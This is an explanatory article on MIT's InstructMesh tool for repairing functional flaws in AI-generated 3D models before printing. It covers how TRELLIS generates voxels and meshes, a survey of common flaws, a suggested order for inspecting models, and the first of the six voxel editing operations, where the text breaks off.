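# InstructMesh, MIT's tool for repairing AI-generated 3D models before printing

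## What InstructMesh is and the problem it addresses

InstructMesh is a research tool for repairing AI-generated 3D models before printing. Users generate a model from a text or image prompt, then correct the parts that would fail in use. In one example, the researchers prompted for a mug with a dragon-shaped handle and got a convincing dragon attached to a mug with a sealed lid. A print of that model would be only decorative because nobody could pour coffee into it.

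To repair the mug, the user paints over the lid on the screen and writes in ordinary English that the mug should be open. A language model turns the sentence into one of six fixed editing operations, in this case one that removes material. The program then shows a preview on the 3D model, with red for material it will remove and green for material it will add. If the red covers the lid but not the dragon, the user confirms. The program rebuilds the 3D model in under a minute and shows it next to the old one. The researchers printed their repaired mug, which is open at the top.

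### From prompt to printed object

InstructMesh uses a 3D generator and a large language model (LLM). The 3D generator, Microsoft's TRELLIS, is a machine-learning system that produces a three-dimensional shape from a written description or a picture. The LLM is OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, which has learned from very large amounts of text to continue and answer text. The InstructMesh team did not train either model, but built the interface and the editing operations that connect them.

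Most generators deliver their result as a mesh, a surface of small triangles joined along their edges. The file lists the corner points and records which three belong to each triangle. A mesh describes only the surface of an object, not the material inside. In a working mug, the surface runs up the outer wall, over the rim, down the inner wall and across the floor of the cavity, and the solid material lies between the outer and inner surfaces. In a sealed mug, the surface continues straight across the top. Deleting the lid's triangles can leave a bare edge where the rim should be and, if the generator never made a cavity, no inner wall. To make the mug usable, someone has to build the missing surfaces and join them to the old ones without gaps.

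Voxels make this easier. A voxel is a small cube in a 3D grid, like a pixel in an image, and removing a lid made of voxels only requires emptying its cubes. TRELLIS produces a coarse voxel grid, 64 voxels along each side, before it generates the finished mesh. InstructMesh edits this grid, which its designers call the latent representation, and then has TRELLIS generate the triangles again. If the mug is 10 centimetres tall and fills the grid from top to bottom, each voxel is about 1.6 millimetres along each side.

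Before a printer can use a mesh, a program called a slicer has to cut it into thin horizontal layers and write the printer's movements for each layer. The mesh should be watertight, meaning that its surface is completely closed, so that the slicer can distinguish inside from outside. Commercial generators support this step. For example, 3Dnatives (2026) describes a feature from the company Meshy that divides a large model into pieces and exports each as a separate watertight file, ready to slice.

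The slicer doesn't take into account what an object is for. A layer near the top of a working mug has two outlines, one inside the other, and the slicer instructs the printer to put plastic in the ring between them. The same layer of the sealed mug has only one outline, so the slicer instructs the printer to fill it. Both sets of instructions are valid, and the printer will carry out either.

Ordinary mesh-repair software doesn't help here because it fixes errors in the mesh's geometry. A University of Melbourne troubleshooting guide describes typical repairs, such as moving and joining corner points to close small gaps, flipping faces, and adding missing faces. The sealed mug may have none of these errors and still be useless. InstructMesh addresses errors of shape that would stop the printed object from working, and to recognise one, somebody has to know what the object is for.

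### Why the look comes out right and the function wrong

Shipps (2026), in *New tool lets users repair AI-generated 3D models*, attributes the problem to AI models that understand how an object should look but not how it works. That is fair shorthand, but the literal cause is what the models are rewarded for during training.

In a common form of training, the generator produces a shape and the training program draws pictures of it from several viewpoints. It compares them with pictures of the original object from the same viewpoints, then adjusts the generator so as to shrink the difference. Real systems add refinements, and these vary a good deal, but in simplified form the quantity that training tries to reduce is

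loss(M) = Σᵥ d( R(M, v), Iᵥ )

Here M is the generated shape, R(M, v) is the picture of it from viewpoint v, Iᵥ is the picture it should match, and d measures how much two pictures differ. No term in the sum measures whether the shape can hold liquid. Two shapes that give identical pictures from every viewpoint have the same loss, even if they would behave differently in use.

The clearest example is a whistle the team generated in the shape of an ornate seashell, which lacked the air chambers that produce the sound. Those chambers are mostly inside the object and hidden from almost every viewpoint, so a score based on pictures is nearly the same with or without them. The mug is a less certain example because a camera above the rim can see inside. Still, the lid changes only the views from above, where it replaces a shaded hollow with a flat disc of the same outline, while the dragon is visible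 from nearly every angle. Image prompts probably make the problem worse, because a single photograph of a mug from the side does not show whether it is open, and the generator has to fill in the rest.

Some flaws are easy to see. The team's butterfly-shaped eyeglass frames had filled-in lenses, a bridge that was too thin, and arms that did not connect to the front. A gap between an arm and the frame may take up only a few pixels, so it adds little to the loss, but it keeps the glasses from staying on the wearer's face. A denim-styled knee brace looked right but had no openings for its straps. On a shrimp-shaped shell for a small vibrating robot, the front and back legs would have cancelled the robot's forward motion. Sharper images would not have revealed this flaw, because it depends on how the legs meet the floor.

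Generators don't always produce a sealed mug. They learn from collections that presumably include plenty of open mugs, and a generator that copies their appearance closely will often copy the opening too. But when the team had TRELLIS recreate popular designs from Thingiverse, a site where people share printable models, nearly 80 percent of the results had structural flaws.

Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues, who are outside the project, also write in *Making Physical Objects with Generative AI and Robotic Assembly* (2025) that turning generated models into physical objects is still difficult because of physical constraints. In January 2026, MIT News reported that researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) see problems with mechanical integrity as a key reason why homes and shops are not yet full of AI-designed phone cases and pots.

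Mechanical integrity is a somewhat different problem from the sealed lid. Fabbaloo's *New MIT AI System Designs Structurally Sound 3D Printable Objects* uses the example of a shelf, which can have the right shape and still buckle under its load. InstructMesh lets a user thicken a part that looks weak, but it does not calculate how much load the part will bear.

The usual remedy for a bad result is to reword the prompt and run the generator again. Stevenson (2026), in *Meshy Edit Lets Users Regenerate Selected Parts of AI 3D Models*, points out that each run regenerates the whole model and may spoil parts that were fine. A new run might produce a mug that is open but has a worse dragon. Repairing the mug by hand in a modelling program such as Blender keeps the dragon, but many people who use text prompts lack the skills to do this. InstructMesh is meant for them. It restricts the edit to the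 area in and around the painted region, and the user does not have to edit the mesh's triangles by hand.

It also leaves the generator's training unchanged, so the user has to supply the missing knowledge of function. Faruqi, the project's lead author, told Shipps that the team wanted to combine "the talents of 3D generators and the reasoning skills of LLMs". GPT-4 does quite narrow reasoning in InstructMesh, where it receives the written instruction and selects an operation and its settings from a fixed list. It does not interpret the shape, and the painted region determines where the edit goes. No part of the program searches for flaws, so the mug will be printed with its lid on unless the user notices the lid.

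That division of labour matters more as generated models spread. Printables, the model-sharing site of the printer maker Prusa Research, lets users exclude AI-generated models from search results or hide them entirely. Stevenson (2026), in *Could AI Generators Eventually Replace 3D Model Repositories?*, connects the filter with the many makers who object to AI designs, particularly designs that nobody has ever printed successfully. By contrast, Bambu Lab, a rival printer maker, keeps adding AI tools to its site MakerWorld, including Aimia, a modelling environment intended to take a person from a first idea to something printable. Filtering helps other people avoid untested models, but it doesn't help the person who wants the dragon mug.

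### Who built it, and what is public

InstructMesh comes from the HCI (human-computer interaction) Engineering Group at CSAIL, with collaborators at Google, Northeastern University and the University of Washington. The paper has thirteen authors, led by Faraz Faruqi, who received his MIT doctorate in 2026 and now works at Google. Stefanie Mueller, the senior author, heads the group. Much of the group's work is on new ways of making physical objects. On her MIT page, Mueller says part of this work is getting generative AI to account for physical properties, because the models it produces now may look good and then break.

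Three MIT programmes funded InstructMesh: the MIT-Google Program for Computing Innovation, the MIT-HPI Collaborative Research Program (a partnership with the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany), and the MIT Felicis Program. Google both helped fund the work and employs some of its authors. It has no obvious stake in making the underlying models look good, since TRELLIS and GPT-4 both come from competitors.

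The team posted the paper as a preprint on 28 August 2026, and MIT's news office published Shipps's article on 1 October. The paper appeared at the ACM Symposium on User Interface Software and Technology (UIST) in Detroit, held from 2 to 5 November. The work suits an interface conference because InstructMesh's main novelty is a way for untrained people to direct changes to a shape, and much of the paper's evidence concerns whether they can do so.

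InstructMesh does not appear to be available for download. The team has released a paper, a video and a project page, all linked from Mueller's page. In the paper, they promise to open-source the implementation so that others can study it with more generators, but they give no date. Mueller's page has no link to code for InstructMesh, though it has one for ChromoLCD, another of the group's 2026 projects. Web searches in early December 2026 found neither a code repository nor a public demo.

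There is reason to expect that the code will eventually be released. Faruqi has shared earlier tools freely with people who print at home, and has said that open-source models made the research possible. Until then, anyone outside the team who wants to try InstructMesh on their own models has to rebuild it. A capable programmer could reconstruct a good part of it from the paper, whose appendices contain pseudocode for all six operations and descriptions of the twelve presets, which are versions of the operations with settings already tuned for particular repairs. The original runs as a web page connected to a cloud server with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, so a home user would probably also need to rent a machine.

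## Generating the first model with TRELLIS

InstructMesh edits the dragon mug partway through TRELLIS's process of turning a prompt into a mesh. Microsoft Research developed TRELLIS with two Chinese universities and released the code and the trained models. *Structured 3D Latents for Scalable and Versatile 3D Generation* (Xiang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator with two stages. The first stage determines which voxels are occupied in a 64 by 64 by 64 grid, called the latent voxel grid. The second stage attaches a short list of numbers to each occupied voxel to describe the finer shape and colour of the surface there. Another network, the decoder, turns the voxels and their numbers into a mesh.

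### From prompt to voxels

TRELLIS first converts the prompt into lists of numbers called feature vectors. For text it uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and for images it uses DINOv2, an image-analysis model from Meta. Both stages take in these vectors through cross-attention. At each layer, the network compares every position in the object with every vector from the prompt, then mixes in the vectors, giving the best matches the most weight. The part of the prompt about a dragon can therefore affect the handle more than the base.

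Both stages generate by a method called rectified flow, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible object. To train it, the team took a real example x₀ and an equally large set of random numbers ε, and blended them:

x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t runs from 0, where the blend is the clean example, to 1, where it is pure noise. As t increases, the blend changes at a constant rate, ε − x₀. The network receives a blend, its value of t and the prompt, and has to predict that rate. Training reduces the average squared error of the prediction:

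L(θ) = E ‖ v(x(t), t) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

In this formula, v is the network's prediction, θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and E is the average over many examples, noise samples and values of t.

Suppose the training example is a single number, 2, and the noise is −1. The halfway blend is then 0.5 and the correct rate is −3. Generation runs the process backwards, so it starts from −1, subtracts −3 and arrives at 2. One step would be enough if the prediction were perfect, but pure noise is compatible with many objects, and a network that minimises squared error will predict roughly their average. TRELLIS therefore takes 50 small steps and makes a new prediction at each. As a shape emerges, fewer objects remain compatible with it, so the predictions become more specific.

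The prompt narrows the choice further. The team left the prompt out of a tenth of the training examples, so the network also learned to generate without one. To generate an object, TRELLIS makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them.

The latent voxel grid has 262,144 voxels, each either occupied or empty. That is a lot to generate at once, and flow works on continuous numbers rather than yes-or-no values. The team therefore trained a small network to compress the grid to 16 positions along each side, with eight numbers at each position, and to expand it again almost without loss. The first stage runs its 50 steps on the compressed grid, and TRELLIS then expands the result to the full grid.

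### From voxels to mesh

At this point the mug is a blocky outline. The second stage also starts from noise and, guided by the prompt and the voxels' positions, generates a feature vector of eight numbers for each occupied voxel. An average object has about 20,000 occupied voxels, so this stage generates about 160,000 numbers.

To give these numbers meaning, the team rendered 150 images of each training object from all around and ran them through DINOv2. They projected each occupied voxel onto every image and averaged the features at the points where it landed. An encoder, which TRELLIS doesn't need when it generates from a prompt, compressed each average to eight numbers. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the procedure makes no exception for voxels hidden from the cameras, so a voxel on the wall of a whistle's air chamber gets its features from whatever part of the outer shell lies in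 front of it.

The decoder divides each occupied voxel into 64 smaller cells, four along each side, which gives the mesh the detail of a grid with 256 cells along each side. On a mug 10 centimetres tall, these cells are about 0.4 millimetres wide. At the corners of each cell, the decoder predicts the signed distance to the surface, which is positive outside the material and negative inside it. The surface lies where this distance passes through zero, and an extraction method called FlexiCubes places triangles there. The decoder learned to do this through comparisons of images showing depth and surface direction.

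*InstructMesh* (Faruqi, Hradilak and colleagues, 2026) attributes flaws such as the sealed lid to this kind of image-based training. For TRELLIS, that explanation fits the decoder better than the first stage, which learned from the voxel grids of actual 3D objects. On the 10-centimetre mug, a lid 8 centimetres across is a disc of about 2,000 voxels, and an error there counts as much in training as an error of the same size anywhere else. If the first stage closes the mug, more likely causes are the choice of training objects and a prompt that leaves unclear whether the mug is open.

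That choice favoured looks. The team drew about 500,000 objects from four public collections and kept only those whose automatic rating for visual appeal, averaged over four rendered views, was above a threshold. They did not select for how well the objects work or print. The largest collection, Objaverse-XL, includes models from Thingiverse, but the team used only its portions from GitHub and Sketchfab, a site for viewing and sharing 3D models on screen.

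### What the grid records of a hollow object

Xiang and colleagues define occupied voxels as those that the object's surface passes through, so the solid interior is not included. Two later papers on 3D generation, *UniLat3D* (2025) and *SK-Adapter* (2026), describe TRELLIS in the same way. The reported average of 20,000 occupied voxels also fits this definition, since a ball that fills the grid has roughly 19,000 voxels along its surface and 137,000 in its whole volume.

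An open mug has one layer of occupied voxels for the outside of the wall and another for the inside. A wall 4 millimetres thick spans only two or three voxels, so the two layers almost touch. A sealed mug has only the outer layer if it is solid, or if it is hollow with a wall thinner than one voxel. The grid can be identical for these two sealed mugs, so the difference between them has to come from the feature vectors and the decoder.

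Before FlexiCubes extracts the surface, the TRELLIS decoder assigns every empty voxel a signed distance of 1.0. This value must mean "outside", because most empty voxels lie in the air around the object. But the empty voxels in the middle of the solid lump get the same value. Applied as stated, this rule would turn the lump into a shell with a second surface on its inner side, unless a later clean-up step removes that surface.

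This is convenient for someone who wants to open the mug, because there are no occupied voxels to remove under the lid, even if the model was supposed to be solid. Once the lid's voxels are gone, the remaining shell should become the wall. But a single layer of voxels makes a wall only about 1.6 millimetres thick on this mug, which may need thickening before it is strong enough to use. InstructMesh also allows users to fill a cavity with voxels, but this produces a solid block, which was rare in the decoder's training data.

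TRELLIS has more trouble with hidden interiors than with surfaces visible from outside. In *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation*, the paper on its successor TRELLIS.2, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well several systems could encode a known object and decode it again. For an object scaled to 10 centimetres long, the first TRELLIS had a typical error of about 0.2 millimetres on surfaces visible from outside, and about 0.9 millimetres when internal surfaces were included. The researchers were comparing TRELLIS with their own newer system, but several of them had also built the first one. They attribute its trouble with complex structures to the same reliance on pictures.

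### Why the intermediate result can be edited

Between its two stages, TRELLIS has a complete list of occupied voxels. Each voxel has a known position, so a region painted on the mesh corresponds to particular voxels. Editing the list only requires adding or deleting voxels, and the later steps can process the edited list just as they would the original. Some other generators represent an object as an unordered set of feature vectors, where no particular vector corresponds to a part such as a lid, so there is no obvious way to delete that part.

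Xiang and colleagues already used this property for editing. In one method, they kept the voxels and reran the second stage with a new prompt, which put different details on the same overall shape. In another, they drew a box around part of the object and regenerated its contents with both stages to fit the surroundings and a prompt. The generator determines the shape inside the box, so a box around the mug's lid might well produce another lid. InstructMesh instead adds and removes voxels by fixed geometric rules.

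The TRELLIS team lists the two-stage process as a limitation because generating everything in one pass can be more efficient. *UniLat3D* proposes a generator that does so. A single-stage design need not produce a plain voxel grid before the mesh, and without that grid InstructMesh would have nothing to edit.

InstructMesh saves the latent structure (the voxel grid and its features) alongside the finished mesh so that the decoder can produce a new mesh after each edit. As its designers describe it, InstructMesh therefore repairs models that it has generated. A mesh downloaded from Thingiverse has no saved grid, so a user would have to convert it to TRELLIS's format first.

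Faruqi and colleagues report that generating a model from an image took an average of 31.7 seconds (standard deviation 3.7) on their server, which had an Intel processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and one NVIDIA L4 graphics card. Applying an edit to a region raised the average to 43.7 seconds (standard deviation 5.2). The TRELLIS paper gives a generation time of about 10 seconds. The L4 is fairly modest by data-centre standards, which probably explains much of the gap.

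### TRELLIS.2 and SAM 3D

The first TRELLIS is two years old, and generators have improved quickly since. In the 2024 TRELLIS user study, participants chose its result in 94.5 percent of comparisons based on image prompts. In the TRELLIS.2 study a year later, with about 40 participants and newer rival models, the first TRELLIS got 6.4 percent of the votes and TRELLIS.2 got 66.5 percent. Participants in both studies judged visual quality and resemblance to the prompt, so we can't tell from the results whether mugs made by the newer generators are open.

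TRELLIS.2 takes an image as its prompt. It has about 4 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest version of its predecessor. It generates objects at 512, 1,024 or 1,536 voxels along each side, compared with 256 for the first TRELLIS's meshes. Xiang and colleagues report that these three sizes take about 3, 17 and 60 seconds on an NVIDIA H100. The H100 is far more powerful than the L4, so these times aren't comparable with InstructMesh's.

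The bigger change in TRELLIS.2 is its surface format, O-Voxel, which doesn't use signed distances. Each voxel on the surface stores the position of one corner point of the mesh, three yes-or-no values for whether the surface crosses particular edges of the voxel, and a weight that determines how to split faces into triangles. Because the format doesn't need to distinguish inside from outside, it can describe a single open sheet or a chamber sealed within a solid body. The team also changed the training images, placing some virtual cameras so that their views cut through the outer surface and showed what was behind it.

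This should help with objects like the seashell whistle. In the test of encoding and decoding known objects, the typical error with internal surfaces included fell from 0.9 to less than 0.02 millimetres, again for an object 10 centimetres long. But copying existing air chambers is easier than inventing them from a photograph.

Meta's SAM 3D is for objects in ordinary photographs, where other things may partly hide them. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the two-stage design of TRELLIS. The first model predicts a coarse shape on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, along with the object's orientation, position and size. A second model adds detail and colour to the occupied voxels, and a decoder produces the mesh. For part of the training data, people picked which of eight candidate shapes best matched a photograph. Their choices teach the generator more about what looks right to people than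 about how objects function.

Faruqi and colleagues write that their approach carries over to both systems because both have an intermediate voxel structure, but they tested it only on the first TRELLIS, the 2024 model. The keywords on Shipps's article list TRELLIS without specifying the version.

The claim is plausible for SAM 3D, which has a grid of the same size and closely related decoders. TRELLIS.2 also generates occupied voxels first. *Tetris3D* (2026) and *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026), two October 2026 papers that build on it, both describe that step. But these voxels are not much smaller than before. The grid has 32 voxels along each side for output at a resolution of 512, 64 for 1,024 and 96 for 1,536, so a much sharper mesh would not bring much finer edits.

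A more serious doubt is whether TRELLIS.2 would leave a proper rim on the mug. In the first TRELLIS, the surface is the boundary between positive and negative distances, so it should close up by itself wherever someone removes voxels. O-Voxel has no equivalent rule. The supplement to *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* describes a conversion procedure that creates a face only where all four of the voxels it connects exist. Removing a lid could therefore leave a bare edge, and the mesh would not be watertight. TRELLIS.2 might still produce a proper rim if its geometry stage ran again after the edit, but somebody would have to test this. The twelve presets would also need checking, since the team tuned them on models from the first TRELLIS.

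## Finding the flaws in a generated model

Faruqi and colleagues surveyed a set of TRELLIS-generated models to learn which flaws are common, and so which repairs InstructMesh should offer. They list automatic flaw detection as future work, so for now users have to inspect the models themselves.

### The survey of 120 models

The team started from the 100 most popular designs on Thingiverse. They skipped designs that come as separate parts with no assembled version, because current generators produce a single mesh. A Thingiverse design can contain several models, and the final sample had 120. The team rendered one image of each model and prompted TRELLIS with it to get a reconstruction to compare with the original.

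Two annotators with expertise in 3D modelling compared each pair and described every problem, and the change it called for, in ordinary language. They discussed their notes until they agreed on the problems. Each then sorted the descriptions into groups, and together they merged and redefined the groups over several rounds until no new ones emerged, which left nine categories. They then returned to their first descriptions and assigned each problem to one or more categories.

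The team doesn't report how often its two experts disagreed before their discussions, so it is hard to tell whether another pair would have categorized the flaws the same way. Some categories also overlap. A cup with no cavity could be a hollowing error, a missing opening, or both, because the team's definition of a missing opening includes a missing space for liquid.

| Flaw | What is wrong | Share of models | Everyday example |
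|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous artifacts | Unintended bumps, extensions or loose pieces | 65.8% | A vase with a lump under its base |
| Missing openings | No hole, vent or cavity where the object needs one | 48.6% | The dragon mug with its sealed lid |
| Hollowing errors | A solid part is hollow, or a hollow part is solid | 36.9% | A coat hook that is only a shell |
| Fused or duplicated features | Features run together, or appear twice | 27% | A cup with a second handle against the first |
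| Wall thickness issues | Walls are uneven or too thin | 20.7% | A plant pot with one paper-thin side |
| Fused joints | Parts that should turn or bend form one lump | 13.5% | A box whose hinge is a solid bar |
| Broken or missing bridges | Parts that should connect do not | 10.8% | Glasses whose arms do not reach the frame |
| Topological errors | The mesh has gaps, tears or ambiguous surfaces | 9.9% | A bowl with a slit in its surface |
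| Truncated features | A part stops too early | 9.9% | A phone stand with half a front lip |

The mug and the glasses are the team's own objects, and the other examples are illustrations.

### Reading the figures

Of the 120 models, 94 (78.3 percent) had more than one type of flaw. Press coverage puts the share with any flaw at nearly 80 percent, which is probably too low because the 94 don't include models with only one type. Faruqi and colleagues don't report how many models had at least one flaw.

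The shares in the table don't seem to be out of 120 models either, but out of 111. All nine match whole numbers of models out of 111, from 73 with extraneous artifacts down to 11 with truncated features, and no other total up to 120 fits them all. Only two of the nine fit a total of 120, where a share of 48.6 percent, for example, would be 58.3 models. The nine counts add up to 270 issues, which is 2.43 per model for 111 models and 2.25 for 120, so the reported average of 2.4 also fits 111.

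The paper does not explain why its percentages are based on 111 models rather than 120. The team may have left out nine models that had no flaws, in which case 92.5 percent of the reconstructions had at least one flaw and missing openings affected 45 percent of the full sample. The nine may also have been excluded for another reason. The order of the categories is the same either way, so the omission matters little to someone deciding which flaws to look for.

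A bigger limitation is that the 78.3 percent is a poor estimate of how often a text prompt, like the one for the dragon mug, will produce a flawed model. The survey measured how well TRELLIS copies an existing object from one picture. TRELLIS had to fill in whatever the picture didn't show, and the annotators could compare those parts with the original. Someone who asks for a dragon mug has no original to match, and any mug that works will do, so the survey may overstate the problem. But a picture from a good angle at least shows that a mug is open, while a short text prompt may not mention it. Prompts for unusual combinations, such as a whistle that is also a seashell, may be harder still.

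Faruqi and colleagues reasonably justify the sample by pointing out that popular Thingiverse designs reflect what novices most commonly make. But the survey treated those designs as correct, and models made by people have functional flaws too. In *Functionalization via Structure Completion and Motion Rectification*, Zhao, Perla and colleagues (2026) write that very few existing 3D models, even those artists made by hand, have all the parts they need to work. Their paper is mainly about furniture models for use on screen, so this probably applies less to designs that thousands of people have printed.

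In *Functionalizing AI-Generated 3D Shapes via Interior Geometry Construction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) work with shapes from three other widely used generators, Hunyuan 3D, Meshy and Tripo 3D. They write that these shapes, made from image or text prompts, usually have missing or incorrect interiors. This is not a measurement, but it suggests that missing openings and hollowing errors are not limited to TRELLIS or to image prompts.

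### An order of inspection

When checking a model for flaws, it makes more sense to start from what the object has to do than from which flaws are most common, because the survey doesn't measure how much harm each flaw does.

The first flaw to look for is a missing opening, because an object without an opening it needs is often useless. The user can list whatever has to pass into, through or out of the object, such as liquid, air, a strap or a cable, and look for the hole each one needs. For example, the team made an octopus-shaped drinks dispenser that pours from its legs. TRELLIS had sealed the head and legs, so the team had to add an opening at the top and a tunnel through every leg.

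The next check is whether each part should be hollow or solid. Tang and colleagues use a teapot to explain why each part needs its own check. The body needs a cavity and the spout needs a channel that connects to it, but the handle should stay solid. Hollowing out the whole teapot would weaken the handle.

A typical home printer prints even a solid part as a skin around a sparse lattice, which the slicer adds to save plastic. If the generator has hollowed a part by mistake, the slicer treats the inside as empty space and adds no lattice. A coat hook with this flaw may look perfect but snap under a heavy coat.

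After that, the user can trace each part that carries weight or holds something in place from end to end. A missing bridge, like the gap between the arms and the front of the butterfly glasses, leaves separate objects in the file, which may all print well but come off the printer in pieces. If a loose piece begins in mid-air, the printer will deposit plastic with nothing beneath it unless the slicer adds a support. A truncated feature is attached but too short, such as half a lip on a phone stand, which lets the phone slide off.

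Following the parts this way also reveals thin spots, where a wall can crack or leak. Home printers that melt plastic usually lay it down in lines about 0.4 millimetres wide, and the slicer may leave out a wall thinner than that.

Extra material is the most common flaw, but it matters mainly where the object touches something else, such as at the base, the grip and any surface that has to fit against another. These places need the closest inspection. A stray bump on a dragon's back looks like part of the dragon, but the same bump under a mug makes it rock on the table, and inside a socket it keeps the other part from going in. Fused and duplicated features matter in the same places. For example, a second handle pressed against the first may leave no room for fingers.

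A check for gaps and tears in the mesh is most useful after the final repair, because each edit in InstructMesh produces a new mesh. Novices in the team's first user study spotted about 90 percent of flaws overall but had the most trouble with these topological errors. Ordinary mesh-repair software is better at finding them. They are worth fixing because a tear can cause the slicer to leave out part of a layer.

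Since the average model in the survey had more than two types of flaw, a user who finds the mug's lid should keep looking.

### Flaws that don't show on screen

Faruqi and colleagues limit their claims to flaws that people can see. They note that overly thin internal walls and problems with tolerances may emerge only in the slicer or after a failed print. A tolerance is the amount by which a size can be off before parts stop fitting together. For example, the lid of a jar has to be slightly smaller than the opening, and a difference of a few tenths of a millimetre, too small to notice on screen, determines whether it sticks, fits or falls in.

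Thickness is hard to judge on screen partly because TRELLIS generates shapes without a real-world size. The user chooses one later, often in the slicer. If the user prints the model at half the height, every wall is half as thick.

The slicer's preview shows a model's layers one at a time, so the user can see whether a mug is solid, where walls are thin, and whether the channel in a teapot's spout reaches the body. Slicing uses no plastic and usually takes a few minutes at most, so it is worth doing before deciding that a model is finished. The preview can't show whether a lid will fit, because printers differ and plastic shrinks as it cools. To check the fit, the user has to print the parts or a small test piece.

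The survey probably missed flaws of this kind. The annotators compared shapes, and the paper mentions no slicing or printing at that stage. Faruqi and colleagues write that the flaws they found span many voxels, so a grid of 64 voxels along each side is fine enough to repair them. But two people comparing shapes by eye would be expected to find mainly large flaws. Smaller defects could be common without appearing in the nine categories, and InstructMesh can't repair anything smaller than a voxel.

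Other software already automates part of the inspection. Tang and colleagues use a vision-language model, which processes pictures as well as text, to list an object's working parts from rendered views and decide which should be hollow. Their program then discards any generated interior and builds a new one, so it doesn't need to check whether the old one was faulty. The method is for objects that depend on their interior space, such as vessels, pipes and cupboards, so it wouldn't help with glasses that are missing a bridge. It can also fail on an object like the dragon mug, because the vision-language model may label a lid as part of the body when there is no clear visual boundary between them.

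### Why moving parts are out of scope

Fused joints are the only category in the survey that InstructMesh does not try to repair. Removing material is not enough to fix a box hinge that has turned into a solid bar, because cutting a gap in the bar would only separate the box from its lid. A working hinge also needs a pin or another connector that holds the two parts together and lets one of them turn.

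Zhao and colleagues, who add working hinges and rails to furniture models, describe a cabinet with other flaws. Its door has no hinge, its drawer has no rails, and the door hits the side panel when it moves. Fixing the door therefore requires a hinge with its axis in the right position and a clear path through the door's whole range of movement.

People also often make mistakes when labelling how a model's parts move. PartNet-Mobility is a collection of 3D models with such labels. According to Zhao and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the labelled movements for its storage furniture have errors in the axis or the range. InstructMesh has no information about axes, and its still preview would not show parts colliding.

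The voxel grid is also too coarse for most joints. Hinges printed already assembled usually need a gap of a few tenths of a millimetre. Removing one layer of voxels from a 10-centimetre model opens a gap several times as wide, so the pin would wobble or drop out.

Faruqi and colleagues give a broader reason: current generators do not yet support mechanisms such as hinges or interlocking parts. That is true of TRELLIS, which outputs one mesh with no record of which parts should move, but less true of the field as a whole. Zhao and colleagues cite ArtLLM, a 2026 system that predicts an object's parts and joints and generates a model with both, though they say it does not insert physical connectors. A virtual joint may be enough for animation or simulation, but a printed box needs a physical pin.

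The exclusion affects few models, according to the survey. Fused joints account for about 15 of the 270 flaws implied by the table. Their share may be higher among things people want to print, because the team skipped designs that come only as separate parts, some of which are presumably mechanisms.

An object can still move if a bought component moves it. The team's shrimp-shaped robot has a printed shell with no joints, and it crosses a table because a small motor shakes it. The generated model had no space for electronics, and it had opposing legs. Both were errors in a rigid shape, so the team could repair them with InstructMesh by adding a cavity and shortening the legs.

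## Selecting a region and changing its shape

To repair the dragon mug, the user turns on the Highlight Region tool and paints over the lid. The brush marks triangles on the finished mesh, but the edit takes place in the latent voxel grid that TRELLIS produced earlier. InstructMesh therefore finds the voxels near the paint, adds or removes some of them by a fixed geometric rule, and uses the decoder to build a new mesh.

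### From painted triangles to voxels

The mesh and the grid use different coordinates. InstructMesh matches them by fitting the mesh's bounding box, the smallest box that contains it, to the grid. This takes a rotation, a change of scale and a shift:

u = s R x + t

Here x is a point on the mesh, R is the rotation, s is the scale, t is the shift, and u is the point's position in the voxel grid. The rotation is probably needed because 3D file formats differ in which axis points up. For a mug 100 millimetres tall that fills the grid from top to bottom, s is 0.64 voxels per millimetre. A point on the lid at a height of 99 millimetres lands at 63.36, which is in the top layer because the layers are numbered from 0 to 63.

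InstructMesh cuts out the painted triangles as small separate meshes, places them in the voxel grid and measures from them, rather than just deleting the voxels that contain painted triangles. Depending on the operation, it may calculate each voxel's distance from a painted patch, or whether the voxel lies in the space between several patches.

One edit can use patches that don't touch. To reconnect an arm of the butterfly glasses, the user paints the end of the arm and the spot on the frame where it should attach, and InstructMesh keeps both patches. *3DMorph* (2026) describes an editor that also works on TRELLIS's voxels but confines each edit to a single box. When the researchers edited separate parts of a cactus, the box also included the geometry between them, which the editor could not preserve.

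Painting with a mouse is imprecise, so InstructMesh allows for small mistakes. If the user accidentally marks a few triangles on the dragon's wing, the program discards them because it ignores any connected patch below a minimum size. If the user misses a few triangles in the middle of the lid, the edit usually covers them anyway, because operations act on voxels within a set distance of the paint, called the proximity radius. With a radius of one voxel, the edit still covers an unpainted strip up to two voxels wide, or about 3 millimetres on this mug.

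The same radius can extend an edit past the painted region. If one of the dragon's claws rests on the edge of the lid, the claw's tip may disappear along with the lid. A user who wants a very small hole might also paint a patch below the minimum size, which the program discards as accidental. Both problems should be visible in the preview, which displays the changed voxels before the decoder runs.

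### The six operations

Extrude, expand and fill add voxels, while trim, erode and flatten remove them. The formulas below are reconstructed from the paper's verbal descriptions, so the official pseudocode may differ in detail. V is the set of occupied voxels before the edit, V′ is the set afterwards, S is the painted surface, and p is the centre of a voxel. All distances are in voxels.

Extrude lengthens a part, such as the half-finished lip of a phone stand. It averages the normals of the painted triangles (the directions in which they face) and adds voxels in that direction:

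n = Σ nᵢ / ‖Σ nᵢ‖

V′ = V ∪ { s + k n : s ∈ S, k = 1, 2, …, h }

Here nᵢ is the outward normal of triangle i, and h is the number of voxels the part grows by. The program rounds each new position to the nearest voxel. Averaging the normals works well for a flat patch. But if the user paints equal areas of the top and front of the lip, the average normal points diagonally and the lip grows at 45 degrees. If the paint goes all the way around a rod, the normals cancel out and there is no direction to extrude in.

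Expand thickens a part by adding every voxel within a radius r of the paint:

V′ = V ∪ { p : dist(p, S) ≤ r }

This suits a plant pot with one paper-thin side, because the new layer follows the curve of the wall.

Fill adds the voxels inside the convex hull of the selection, the shape that a rubber sheet would take if stretched tightly around all the painted patches:

V′ = V ∪ { p : p ∈ hull(S) }

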